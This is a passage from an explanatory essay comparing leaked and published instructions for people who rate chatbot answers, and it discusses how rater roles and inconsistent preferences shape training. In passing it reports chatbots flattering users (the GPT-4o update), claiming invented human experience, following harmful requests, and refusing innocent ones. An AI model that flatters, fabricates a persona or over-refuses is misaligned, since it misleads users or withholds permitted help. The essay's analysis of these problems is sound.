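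Lily raters have an important advantage over users who vote on their own conversations, because the praise isn't meant for them. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant will tend to like the answer, while a stranger reading both is much more likely to notice that the plan doesn't identify any customers.

### What Lily's raters penalize

The guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters mark down several faults of style. The illustrations here are invented, except for the phrases in quotation marks:

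- *Flattery.* The chatbot praises an ordinary question or a weak poem. Praise for a line that really is good should be acceptable.
- *Forced mimicry.* A teenager writes in slang, and the chatbot strains to answer in the same slang.
- *Patronizing assumptions.* Someone asks how to fill in a tax form, and the chatbot tells her to take a deep breath.
- *Claims of human experience.* ChatGPT can say "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like."
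- *Clutter.* A two-sentence answer arrives with headings and bullet points.
- *Misplaced emoji.* A party popper follows a question about a redundancy payment.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists the permitted and forbidden phrases, and also lists overuse of "AI-speak" as a fault. According to IBTimes Australia's summary of Cox's investigation, OpenAI's broader aim is more restrained and professional language.

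The rule on human experience has the most to do with honesty. A chatbot that calls itself a chef is making a false claim that makes its recipe seem more authoritative than it is. Telling a grieving person "I know what that's like" is kinder, but it comforts them only if they believe it. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, explains the reasoning behind this kind of rule. ChatGPT may use familiar words like "think" and "remember" because they help nontechnical people understand what is happening, but a fictional backstory or a fear of death would invite "unhealthy dependence and confusion". The rule presumably has an exception for fiction, since a user who asks ChatGPT to play a chef in a sketch is unlikely to be deceived.

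Several of these rules can conflict. An answer should be warm without flattering, and it should suit the user without mimicking them. Suppose a man writes that he has finally left a job he hated. One rater might find "Good for you" appropriately warm, while another who thinks he has made a mistake might consider it flattery. One Lily worker said the guidelines often changed and contradicted themselves, according to Tom's Hardware. Some contradiction may be unavoidable, because OpenAI is asking for a balance and most written rules push in a single direction. Because the guidelines change often, a 5 from March may not mean the same as a 5 from June.

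Raters on Lily don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, even though the guide includes accuracy in its definition of an excellent response. A smooth, modest answer with a subtle error could therefore get a 7. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks facts. If so, the division of labour is sensible, but OpenAI has to decide how much weight to give each team's scores, and it got that balance wrong in the GPT-4o update.

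OpenAI already publishes much of the thinking behind such rules. It released its *Model Spec* (2025) into the public domain, partly to "invite public discussion" of how its models behave. The flattery of April 2025 still violated that specification, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out, but publication gave outsiders a standard by which to call the behaviour a failure. Disclosing Lily's style rules, such as the one that ChatGPT shouldn't pretend to be a chef, seems unlikely to harm the company, and it would let outsiders check how OpenAI turns that standard into scores.

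## The instructions published with research datasets

Researchers who release ratings of AI answers often print some of the raters' instructions in an appendix. Most of the best-known examples come from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Skywork AI, so it is more useful to distinguish published instructions from unpublished ones than academic instructions from commercial ones. Some of the same vendors are also involved in both published and leaked projects. OpenAI, for example, hired raters for its research through Scale AI, the company behind Outlier.

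*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes an exception, a dataset created by more than 13,000 volunteers who knew it would be public. They completed over 625,000 tasks, which involved writing prompts and replies, labelling them and ranking the replies.

### What OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters

InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it on the judgments of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. The published instructions show raters a user's request and several answers, and ask whether each answer is:

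- *Helpful.* It follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A helpful answer deals with the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football.
- *Truthful.* It is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of replying that the reason is unclear.
- *Harmless.* It doesn't harm people, property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. Bad real-world advice breaks this rule, as does sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for.

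Truthfulness here includes a kind of groundedness, which Google's raters scored separately. A summary has to stick to the text it summarizes, so adding a correct date that the original doesn't mention makes it less truthful.

The three standards often conflict, and the instructions set an order of priority. For most tasks, raters should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. They should make an exception only if all of these conditions hold:

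1. One answer is much more helpful.
2. That answer is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Under this rule, a thorough answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" with one wrong film date should rank above a flawless answer with almost no information. Google's Bard instructions were similar, describing such an error as minor. A thorough answer about lisinopril with one wrong dose should rank below a flawless answer with almost no information, because it doesn't meet the third condition. The passages Alba quoted from Google's instructions don't include a comparable condition.

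If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, the rater should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or call a tie if the task doesn't make clear which one that is. For borderline cases, raters should imagine that a customer assistant is helping them with the task, and choose the answer they would rather receive. This test suits some requests better than others. The instructions allow violent content when a user asks for it, such as a murder scene for a novel. Few people would expect that from a customer assistant, and raters also had to flag answers that were inappropriate for that role.

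The instructions don't define "much" or "slightly", and the exception can make a careful rater's preferences circular. Suppose answer B is much more helpful and slightly less truthful than answer A, and answer C is much more helpful and slightly less truthful than B. The rater should prefer B to A and C to B. But C may be much less truthful than A, in which case the exception doesn't apply and the rater should prefer A to C. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent all three preferences. If it is trained on the three comparisons equally often, its best fit is to score all three answers the same.

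A separate set of instructions covers tests in which the model continues a sentence that may already be offensive. Raters score the continuation's toxicity from 0 to 2, then say whether it is less toxic than they would expect from the input, as toxic as they would expect, or more toxic. A continuation that repeats a slur from the input could get a 2 for toxicity and still count as no worse than expected. GlobalLogic's rule on repeated content combined these two judgments into one, so a developer that later changed its mind about repetition would have to collect new ratings.

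### Helpfulness came first in training

OpenAI used the published priority rule for its final evaluations, in which raters judged the finished models. While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness to the user before truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues disclose this in the paper and explain that they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the evaluations "since this is what we really care about".

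Suppose a restaurant owner asks for a fake five-star review of her own restaurant. One answer contains the review, and another contains a refusal and an offer to draft a note inviting customers to leave reviews. A rater who puts helpfulness first should choose the fake review, but one following the evaluation instructions should choose the refusal, since a fake review misleads its readers.

OpenAI made the reversal because training a model to put harmlessness first means deciding when it should refuse, and the right answer depends on where a customer uses the model. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would start refusing innocent ones, a problem that Surge AI's safety document later tried to correct.

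Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow a user's instructions, even when this could cause real harm. When a prompt asked for maximum bias, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Prioritizing helpfulness in training probably contributed, but the paper doesn't compare InstructGPT with a version trained under the opposite priority. Putting helpfulness first didn't make the model less truthful overall. In tasks where an answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters may have marked down inventions anyway, since invented details make a summary less helpful.

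Someone who had only the evaluation instructions might well have concluded, wrongly, that OpenAI trained InstructGPT to put truth and safety first, even though the document was genuine. Readers could make the same mistake with any leaked guideline whose purpose is unknown, including the one for Project Lily.

OpenAI also revised its instructions during the project. It had asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate about how someone would use the text. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group or contains violence.

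### How OpenAI chose its raters

OpenAI measured how often candidates agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers. It also scored their replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7 and asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 for the replies, then made the final choice by judgment.

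The raters OpenAI screened for agreement with its researchers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less often than a second group hired without the screening, who agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening may still have served its main purpose of finding people who notice harmful content.

Nineteen of OpenAI's raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. They generally enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the contact with the researchers, though some found the tasks repetitive. These results are much more positive than those of the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Fewer than half of the OpenAI raters responded, and satisfied ones may have been more willing to. Working conditions also differed. OpenAI's raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, while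 Bard's raters had only a comment box.

### How much is left to the rater

OpenAI's researchers learned early that brief instructions can fail. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed raters a news article and several summaries and asked them to select the best. One criterion was that a summary should be "useful and a good summary in general", which is circular. Scale AI ran the quality checks, but the raters rewarded summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor.

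In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) wrote much fuller instructions for judging summaries of Reddit posts. They listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and told raters they would learn to balance them through practice. For some evaluations, raters also gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary that said anything missing from the post, "no matter how small", could get at most 5 for accuracy, and one with a substantial addition or contradiction got about 4. These scoring rules are more precise than calling an error minor, because raters know how many points to take off.

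For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI told raters to penalize a summary for including unimportant details as well as for leaving out important ones. An unnecessary date therefore lowers the score even if it is correct, so a model has less incentive to add doubtful details than under Bard's specificity criterion.

Anthropic took a looser approach, at least in principle. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) says that the researchers largely let raters use their own intuitions to define helpfulness and harmfulness. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

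The appendix complicates that description by showing that Anthropic's raters had a page of expanded instructions on helpfulness, with worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat. One sample answer gives reasonable advice but attributes it to the assistant's son Cody, an expert on animals who lives on the family farm. Raters were told to treat this as dishonest, because an AI has no son. Four years later, Project Lily had a similar rule against phrases like "as a chef". In another of Anthropic's examples, the assistant quotes a flight price of $317 that it has no way to look up, and the instructions call this "a terrible response".

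Raters received much less guidance on harmfulness than on helpfulness. They tried to provoke the AI into saying obnoxious, offensive or harmful things, then chose the more harmful of two answers. A message to selected raters suggested tricks and said they could treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. Anthropic's account that it let raters define the terms therefore fits harmfulness better than helpfulness.

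Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters about 63% of the time, a rate the researchers called poor. In the Reddit project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with theirs 77% of the time on one set of comparisons. Choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and 77% is just over halfway. Detailed instructions probably explain some of the difference. But OpenAI also trained its raters to agree with the researchers and dismissed the weakest performers, and summaries of short posts may be easier to judge than open-ended conversations.

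Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left even more to the rater. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) defines a helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters use a slider from 1 to 8 with no neutral position, so they have to favor one answer even in a near tie. According to the page, the instructions draw partly on OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, but they have no rule about truthfulness or harm, and a rater who enjoys flattery could consistently reward it while following them.

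### Checking facts and skipping tasks

In its expanded instructions, Anthropic asked raters to fact-check plausible, specific claims by the AI and warned them not to reward falsehoods. But Bai and colleagues wrote in the paper that they did not expect raters to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. Anthropic's written rule was stricter than Google's instruction that a rigorous fact check was not needed, but the two may have produced similar ratings.

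Pay may have been one reason. Most of Anthropic's data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who earned a fixed amount per task. Anthropic noted that this encouraged quicker conversations, and found it easier to get very high-quality work from people paid by the hour. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

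Several published instructions let raters skip what they don't understand. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to do, although some used a translation service for simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Hugging Face's raters could do "some light research" on an unfamiliar subject or skip it. Google's skip rule for Gemini was similar until December 2024, when Google replaced it with an unusual one.

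Skywork AI set the strictest rule on checking. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40 million pairs of answers, most of them labelled by AI models. The human raters had to use a search engine for any task that involved fact-checking. To check code, they had an AI model run it. They could consult AI assistants on other questions if they didn't rely on them entirely and made the final judgment themselves. OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for what may have been a similar use of AI, though a company has a better reason to ban AI when it wants to know what people prefer than when it wants to know whether a program works.

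Skywork tested how well different methods reproduced its human labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched the labels 81% of the time and AI models alone 75%. Models that also saw similar examples labelled by people reached 93%. The comparison is a little unfair to the unaided raters, because the people who made the original labels had used AI tools.

Raters took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Fewer than 20 people produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in all, which is at most 0.3% of the dataset. The written protocol still influenced many of the other labels, because AI models received the same guidelines without the sentences about using AI. An AI model also wrote a short guideline for each pair in the human-checked part, and reviewers rated a sample of these guidelines 4 out of 5 on average.

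### What a paper adds to the instructions

Published research often explains how the ratings were used, while leaked guidelines rarely do. Anthropic told raters to choose a button near the middle if two answers were equally good or bad. Its researchers then left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference, so guesses by undecided raters weren't used.

Context matters even more for Anthropic's harmfulness task. Anthropic titled the instructions "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" and told workers that the project was confidential. According to the paper, the researchers wanted examples of harmful answers so that they could train the model to avoid them. Someone who saw only a leaked screenshot could easily have believed that Anthropic was teaching its chatbot to be cruel.

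Stiennon and colleagues also describe a check that could help when guidelines keep changing, as Project Lily's reportedly do. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources and tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other. This rate stayed roughly constant; a change would have suggested that the raters' standards were drifting.

The researchers also found that discussion increases agreement. They agreed with one another on about 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings probably raised agreement in the same way.

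The releases differ in how much of the instructions they make public:

| Project | Company | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, 2019 | OpenAI | Short task instructions |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | OpenAI | An excerpt on comparing summaries, and scoring rules for four qualities |
| Book summaries, 2021 | OpenAI | The guidelines for judging summaries |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI | A long excerpt of the evaluation instructions, with a link to the full text; a description of the training priority |
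| Helpful and harmless data, 2022 | Anthropic | Basic instructions, excerpts of the expanded ones, and a message to selected raters |
| Comparison instructions, 2023 | Hugging Face | Full text |
| SynPref-40M, 2025 | Skywork AI | A summary of the human protocol |

### How often papers publish their instructions

These projects are more open than most. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged data, drawn from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers had released usable guidelines for only 34.1% of the tasks. For 90.4% of the tasks they reported how the raters were recruited, and for 18.7% they reported whether the raters were trained.

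The figure for guidelines is uncertain because an AI model labeled the papers, and on a test set of 64 tasks its labels for this question matched the agreed human label only 71.9% of the time. If the error rate was the same in the full survey, the true share could be as high as 62% if every error was a missed guideline, or as low as 6% if every error was a false report of one. It would be close to 34% if the two kinds of error balanced out.

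Human coders also found the question hard. Pairs of them agreed on it for 66.2% of tasks, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.328. One reason may be the survey's own instructions, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues published in full. Coders could answer yes only if someone "could realistically repeat the annotation" from the materials, and careful readers may disagree about whether a few paragraphs in an appendix are enough. The AI model had a looser rule, under which even a dead link could count, so the 34.1% is probably higher than it would have been under the human coders' rule.

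Papers that used raters to build a dataset reported more about their methods than papers that used them to evaluate a model. This is unfortunate because claims that a new chatbot is better than an old one often rest on evaluations. In 2022 a leading group of language-technology conferences introduced a checklist that asks researchers about their data and raters. Reporting had been improving before the checklist, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Journalists may have to rely on leaks to learn what commercial raters are told, and researchers often don't publish their instructions either.

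### Google's public guidelines for search raters

Google has kept the full *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, the rules for the people who assess its search results, on the web since 2015. The document is well over 100 pages long. Raters judge how good a page is and how well a result meets the searcher's needs, with higher standards for subjects such as health and money. Google published these rules even though the owners of millions of websites have a financial reason to study them and imitate a good page, which gave it at least as much reason to fear manipulation as it has with Gemini. It says that the ratings don't directly determine where a page ranks. Guidelines for a chatbot may contain users' conversations or details of unreleased products, which Google would have to remove before publishing them, but the Gemini skip rule contains neither.

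## Whose judgment the instructions ask for

Suppose a rater has to decide whether a chatbot's joke about priests is offensive. She finds it harmless, but she suspects most churchgoers would dislike it, and she is fairly sure the company behind the chatbot would rather not have it told. If her instructions say only to "mark offensive answers", she can't tell which of these opinions to report.

Coyne argues that a rater can extend the judgment of the system's designers, supply evidence about something they don't know, or exercise some independent authority as a representative of the public. Developers seldom say which of these roles they have in mind. The choice affects whom they should hire, how they should word their questions and what they should do when raters disagree.

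### Extension, evidence and authority

Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to read every answer. The developer should hire people who tend to agree with its designers and drop those who often don't. A suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" Disagreement between raters is error, so recording only the majority's verdict loses little. The designers can freely overrule a verdict they dislike, because the raters were only trying to predict what the designers would have said.

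Under *evidence*, designers have a reason to reconsider when they dislike a verdict. If a nurse says a dose is too high, a programmer who thought it was fine should probably change his mind. For factual questions, the developer should hire people who know the subject and ask something like "Given what you know, do you think this model output is true?" Disagreement means somebody is wrong, and a majority vote often helps. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and adding more raters like them makes the result worse.

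Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks. For that, the developer needs either a representative sample or a few people who are unusually good at judging what others think. Disagreement is part of the finding, so if 60% of a sample find a joke offensive, recording it only as "offensive" loses the views of the other 40%.

Coyne suggests asking "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" That question suits good judges of public opinion better than it suits a sample of the public, whose members should report their own reactions. If 30% of people find a joke offensive and everyone knows it, nobody will say that most people do, and the developer will record 0% instead of 30%.

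Under *authority*, raters' verdicts count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. One rater doesn't have that standing, but a random or representative group might. The question should make clear that the raters are deciding something, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Disagreement is then a political matter that the developer has to settle fairly, usually by majority vote, though a minority can lose every time.

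One objection is that contractors can't have authority over a company that can end their contracts. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and let them work without interference. The comparison holds only if the company doesn't interfere either. He cites "jury learning", a 2022 research method in which the developer chooses which groups of raters determine a verdict, and in what proportions. But that choice often allows the developer to control the verdict.

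Some of these roles conflict. A company that selects raters for agreeing with it can't claim that they represent the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because reproducing the designers' opinion is a different task from finding the truth. Coyne allows an exception for designers who want only a true answer, since raters then carry out that wish by looking for the truth. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because it is likely to be right and partly because of how the court chose the jurors.

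### What the wording asks of raters

On Project Lily, raters mark passages that fit or break OpenAI's instructions. This is extension, so a rater who loves emoji still has to mark down a misplaced one. Raters also summarize what the user seems to want, which supplies evidence about the user that OpenAI can't find in its own policies. The two tasks are compatible under Coyne's exception, because the guide Cox quotes makes understanding the user's intent part of an excellent response. But they call for different talents, and someone who applies a style guide perfectly may be poor at working out what a worried 16-year-old is really asking.

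Truthfulness ratings of Gemini's answers should be evidence about facts, so a novice's opinion of the chemistry in an answer has little value, though her opinion of its layout may still be useful. Coyne's main recommendation would address this by having developers collect separate ratings of each quality of an answer from people qualified to judge it.

Microsoft told its Copilot raters, "Your gut reaction as a human viewer matters," according to Cox. A rater's reaction is useful because she is an ordinary viewer, much like the user. Since Microsoft is asking about people's tastes, it needs a varied group of raters and should record a 55–45 split rather than reduce it to a single winner. But whether an edit made unwanted changes is a question of fact. If a rater notices such a change but still likes that picture better, Microsoft can't tell from her choice of winner whether she judged the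 edit's accuracy or followed her taste.

Hugging Face's raters choose "whatever answer you personally find more useful", in Lambert's words. Coyne thinks that simply asking people what they prefer can invite them to exercise authority. But the Hugging Face page contains no method for choosing a representative group and no promise to follow the group's verdict, so it reads more like a request for evidence about what users will like. Raters also have to check for certain faults, such as an answer that promises to do the task and then doesn't, or one that turns into an unrequested conversation between a human and an AI. These checks could conflict with a rater's own preference if she liked the imaginary conversation.

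OpenAI was unusually frank about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. Coyne quotes its researchers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also tested whether candidate raters agreed with them, which fits the idea that raters extend the researchers' own judgment.

Coyne argues that the instruction to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves raters unsure whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. If each rater decides this differently, the ratings mix different standards, which he thinks may partly explain why raters so often disagree. OpenAI's instructions go on to define the three terms, which removes some of the doubt. But for borderline cases OpenAI told raters to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so the raters' own preferences decided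 the cases where the researchers' preferences were hardest to guess.

Coyne also considers it self-defeating that OpenAI asked candidates to name the cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech, since the researchers might lack that knowledge. But his own exception seems to cover this question, because researchers who want to catch insults they wouldn't recognize have a good reason to hire people who would. The question does conflict with the agreement test, because a candidate would lose marks for flagging an insult the researchers had missed.

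### Four answers scored under different rules

The following answers are invented, but they use the two subjects from Google's instructions for Bard. The first question is "Who is Michael Jackson?"

- The *full answer* says that he was an American singer, born in 1958, who became famous with the Jackson 5, made the album *Thriller* and starred in the film *Moonwalker* in 1983. Only the film's date is wrong. It should be 1988.
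- The *short answer* says that he was an American singer.

The second question is "What is lisinopril, and what dose do people start on?"

- The *full answer* explains how the drug lowers blood pressure, mentions that it can cause a dry cough, warns against taking it during pregnancy, and gives the usual starting dose as 20 milligrams a day.
- The *short answer* says that it is a blood pressure drug and that adults usually start on 10 milligrams a day, which is correct.

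Assume for now that the rater has spotted both errors.

Under Bard's helpfulness rule, the full answer about Jackson should easily get the higher rating, because Google called the same mistake minor. The reported text doesn't settle the lisinopril question. Google told raters to make sure that answers weren't inaccurate, but the reports don't include how many points to deduct for a wrong dose. If the full answer would otherwise get 5 points and the short one gets 2, a deduction of 2 points leaves the full answer ahead by 3 to 2, while a deduction of 4 puts it behind by 1 to 2. Google's lisinopril example might include a ruling, but Alba and Popular Science don't report one.

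InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, so the full answer about Jackson again ranks higher. The full answer about lisinopril probably does too, since it explains much more, but this is less certain because the user asked for the dose and a wrong dose isn't much help. OpenAI disclosed the order of priority but not the wording that raters saw during training, so a published source can also be too incomplete to settle a case.

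Under InstructGPT's evaluation priority, the exception for much more helpful answers lets the full answer about Jackson win. The exception doesn't cover medical advice, so the short answer about lisinopril wins, even if a rater considers stating 20 milligrams instead of 10 a slight error.

Under the instructions on Hugging Face's page, the winner is whichever answer the rater finds more useful. Most people would probably choose the full answer about Jackson. Raters could disagree about lisinopril and still be following the instructions, since someone about to take the first tablet might care most about the right dose, while a student writing an essay about blood pressure might prefer the explanation.

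| Rule | Michael Jackson | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, helpfulness | Full answer | Reported text too partial |
| InstructGPT, training | Full answer | Probably the full answer |
| InstructGPT, evaluation | Full answer | Short answer |
| Hugging Face | Probably the full answer | Depends on the rater |

The rules lead to different results for the drug but not for the singer, so an outsider who compared them only on easy questions would conclude that they were much the same.

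In practice, many raters wouldn't notice the wrong dose. Suppose 100 people compare the lisinopril answers under Hugging Face's instructions, and 60 of them don't look up the dose. If 54 of those 60 choose the full answer, along with only 8 of the 40 who do look up the dose, the full answer wins 62 to 38.

How a developer should use that result depends on the raters' role. Under extension, a designer who learns the correct dose can reverse the result. If the ratings are evidence about the fact, the developer should rely on the 40 raters who looked up the dose, who prefer the short answer by 32 to 8. If the ratings are evidence about what users will like, 62% may be a good estimate of the share who would prefer the full answer, because most users won't look up the dose either. Under authority, the full answer wins the vote. Coyne would not hold a vote on this, since he uses medication doses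 as an example of a question that calls for evidence about facts.

### Company policy and personal preference

Some commercial guidelines lay down company policy, while some research instructions are meant to find out what people prefer. xAI told Grok's tutors what the right answer about racism was, and Surge AI ruled on individual jokes. Hugging Face asked raters for a personal choice, and Anthropic said it largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to its raters.

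There are counterexamples on both sides. Microsoft wanted its raters' gut reactions for a commercial product. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers defined success in their Reddit project as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". Coyne classifies Anthropic's raters as sources of evidence, but the worked examples in their instructions look more like extension.

OpenAssistant is an exception because its raters were volunteers, but LAION, the nonprofit that organized the project, still told them not to judge quality by their personal beliefs. They were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to research whether a reply was accurate. If a user asked for an opinion and the reply gave one without breaking the guidelines, a volunteer who disagreed with it was not supposed to let that affect the score.

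Coyne also describes a Google DeepMind project in which raters looked for violations of rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". He counts this as evidence, since an answer either offers financial advice or doesn't. But the rule is also company policy, because DeepMind chose it and a rater who thought that people on low incomes badly needed free financial advice had no way to say so.

OpenAI made some of its policy public in May 2024, when it published the first draft of its Model Spec. It meant the draft to guide the people who create RLHF data, including raters. It had not yet used the draft in that form, though parts came from documentation it had used for RLHF. The draft is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI planned but weaker evidence of what any rater read.

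The table compares examples of leaked and published instructions.

| | Leaked or reported | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Bard: as little as 3 minutes per task | Skywork: raters took 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair |
| Facts | Bard: quick search, no rigorous check | Skywork: search engine required; OpenAssistant: research the facts |
| Skipping | Gemini since December 2024: not for lack of expertise | InstructGPT, Hugging Face, OpenAssistant: allowed |
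| Sensitive content | Surge AI: many specific rulings | InstructGPT: general definition of harm; Anthropic: mostly the rater's own sense |
| Style | Lily: warm, no flattery; Grok: no preaching | InstructGPT: clear, no rambling |
| Whose view counts | Grok, Lily: the company's; Copilot: a typical viewer's | InstructGPT: the researchers'; Hugging Face: the rater's |

The clearest contrast is in the rules on skipping, and even that began only when Google changed its rule. The contrast over sensitive content partly reflects what journalists choose to report. A ruling on a joke about gay French fries is more newsworthy than a page that tells raters to choose the better answer, so leaked documents that only ask for preferences may never reach the public.

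The subject of a rule may be a better guide than whether a company published it. Coyne recommends a different role for raters on each of four subjects, and his recommendations are a useful standard for judging the leaked rules:

- *Style.* He would mostly let the company decide, because the chatbot is its product and no tone is objectively correct. Project Lily fits this well. His argument is easy to accept for emoji but harder for flattery, which can do real damage to a vulnerable user.
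- *Facts.* He wants evidence from people who know the subject. Gemini's old skip rule came closer to this than the new one does.
- *Offensiveness.* He would consult the community's standards. His example is whether a chatbot may reproduce offensive words from popular music. GlobalLogic's guidelines settled a similar question with a rule that an answer may repeat what the user has typed, and the reports don't mention any survey of the people whom the words insult.
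- *Politics.* He would seek binding input from the public. xAI wrote its own rulings instead.

If xAI did filter out left-leaning tutors, as one worker suspected, that would be ordinary good practice under extension. Under authority, it would unfairly deny those tutors a say because of their politics. Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, seemed to have authority in mind when he appealed to the popular vote, but that vote was held to choose a president, not to decide how a chatbot should answer.

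Coyne warns about companies that describe their raters as independent while keeping control. The raters then appear responsible for a harmful answer, even though the company wrote the rule that produced it. OpenAI's admission that InstructGPT followed its researchers' preferences makes clear who is to blame, though it may sound arrogant.

### Whether raters have stable preferences

A developer that asks raters what they prefer assumes that they have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often don't. They start from a classic finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many survey respondents gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These respondents apparently had no settled opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

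Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important. For example, someone rating a neutral answer to a political question may focus on its fairness one day and its evasiveness another, and so give it different scores even though both reactions are sincere.

The researchers looked for such cases in PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets in which people rated items on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs, or 20%.

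They then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as signs of confusion or careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One person saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

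The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of these cases. The researchers had selected cases with large differences, so this figure doesn't measure how many of all ratings are meaningless. Their categories also depend partly on the content. They define a non-attitude as a response to something that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so a greeting was almost bound to count as one. And a person with consistent preferences could still give inconsistent scores if she compared each answer with others she had just seen. She could give the same greeting a 50 after a dull reply and a 10 after a delightful one.

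PluriHarms compared people's ratings of how harmful prompts were when the prompts meant the same thing but used different words. In 71% of 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One rater gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The comparisons came from only three pairs of prompts, so the 17% could change a good deal with other examples.

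Inconsistent ratings did not cancel out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Part of that gap may be an artefact of the scale. If a rater gives every prompt between 90 and 100, her scores can never differ by 15 points, so she will look perfectly consistent even if she barely reads the prompts. A developer that kept only consistent raters might keep her along with the careful ones. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

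Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. Raters' demographic and psychological traits also predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't easily screen for it when hiring. But the researchers accept that many comparisons are straightforward and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry mainly about questions of value, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

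Unstable ratings are more damaging under Coyne's authority role than under extension. Under extension, a developer can check an unstable rating against its designers' own verdict and clarify the rule. Under authority, a group of citizens can settle a question without being right, but it is hard to say that they decided anything if most of them would have voted the other way an hour later.

Microsoft's request for a first impression makes sense because users also form their impressions on the spot. But the raters' impressions still have to be repeatable, which Microsoft could test by showing some raters the same two edited pictures again with left and right swapped. If many of them chose the picture on the left both times, their choices would reflect the pictures' positions on the screen.

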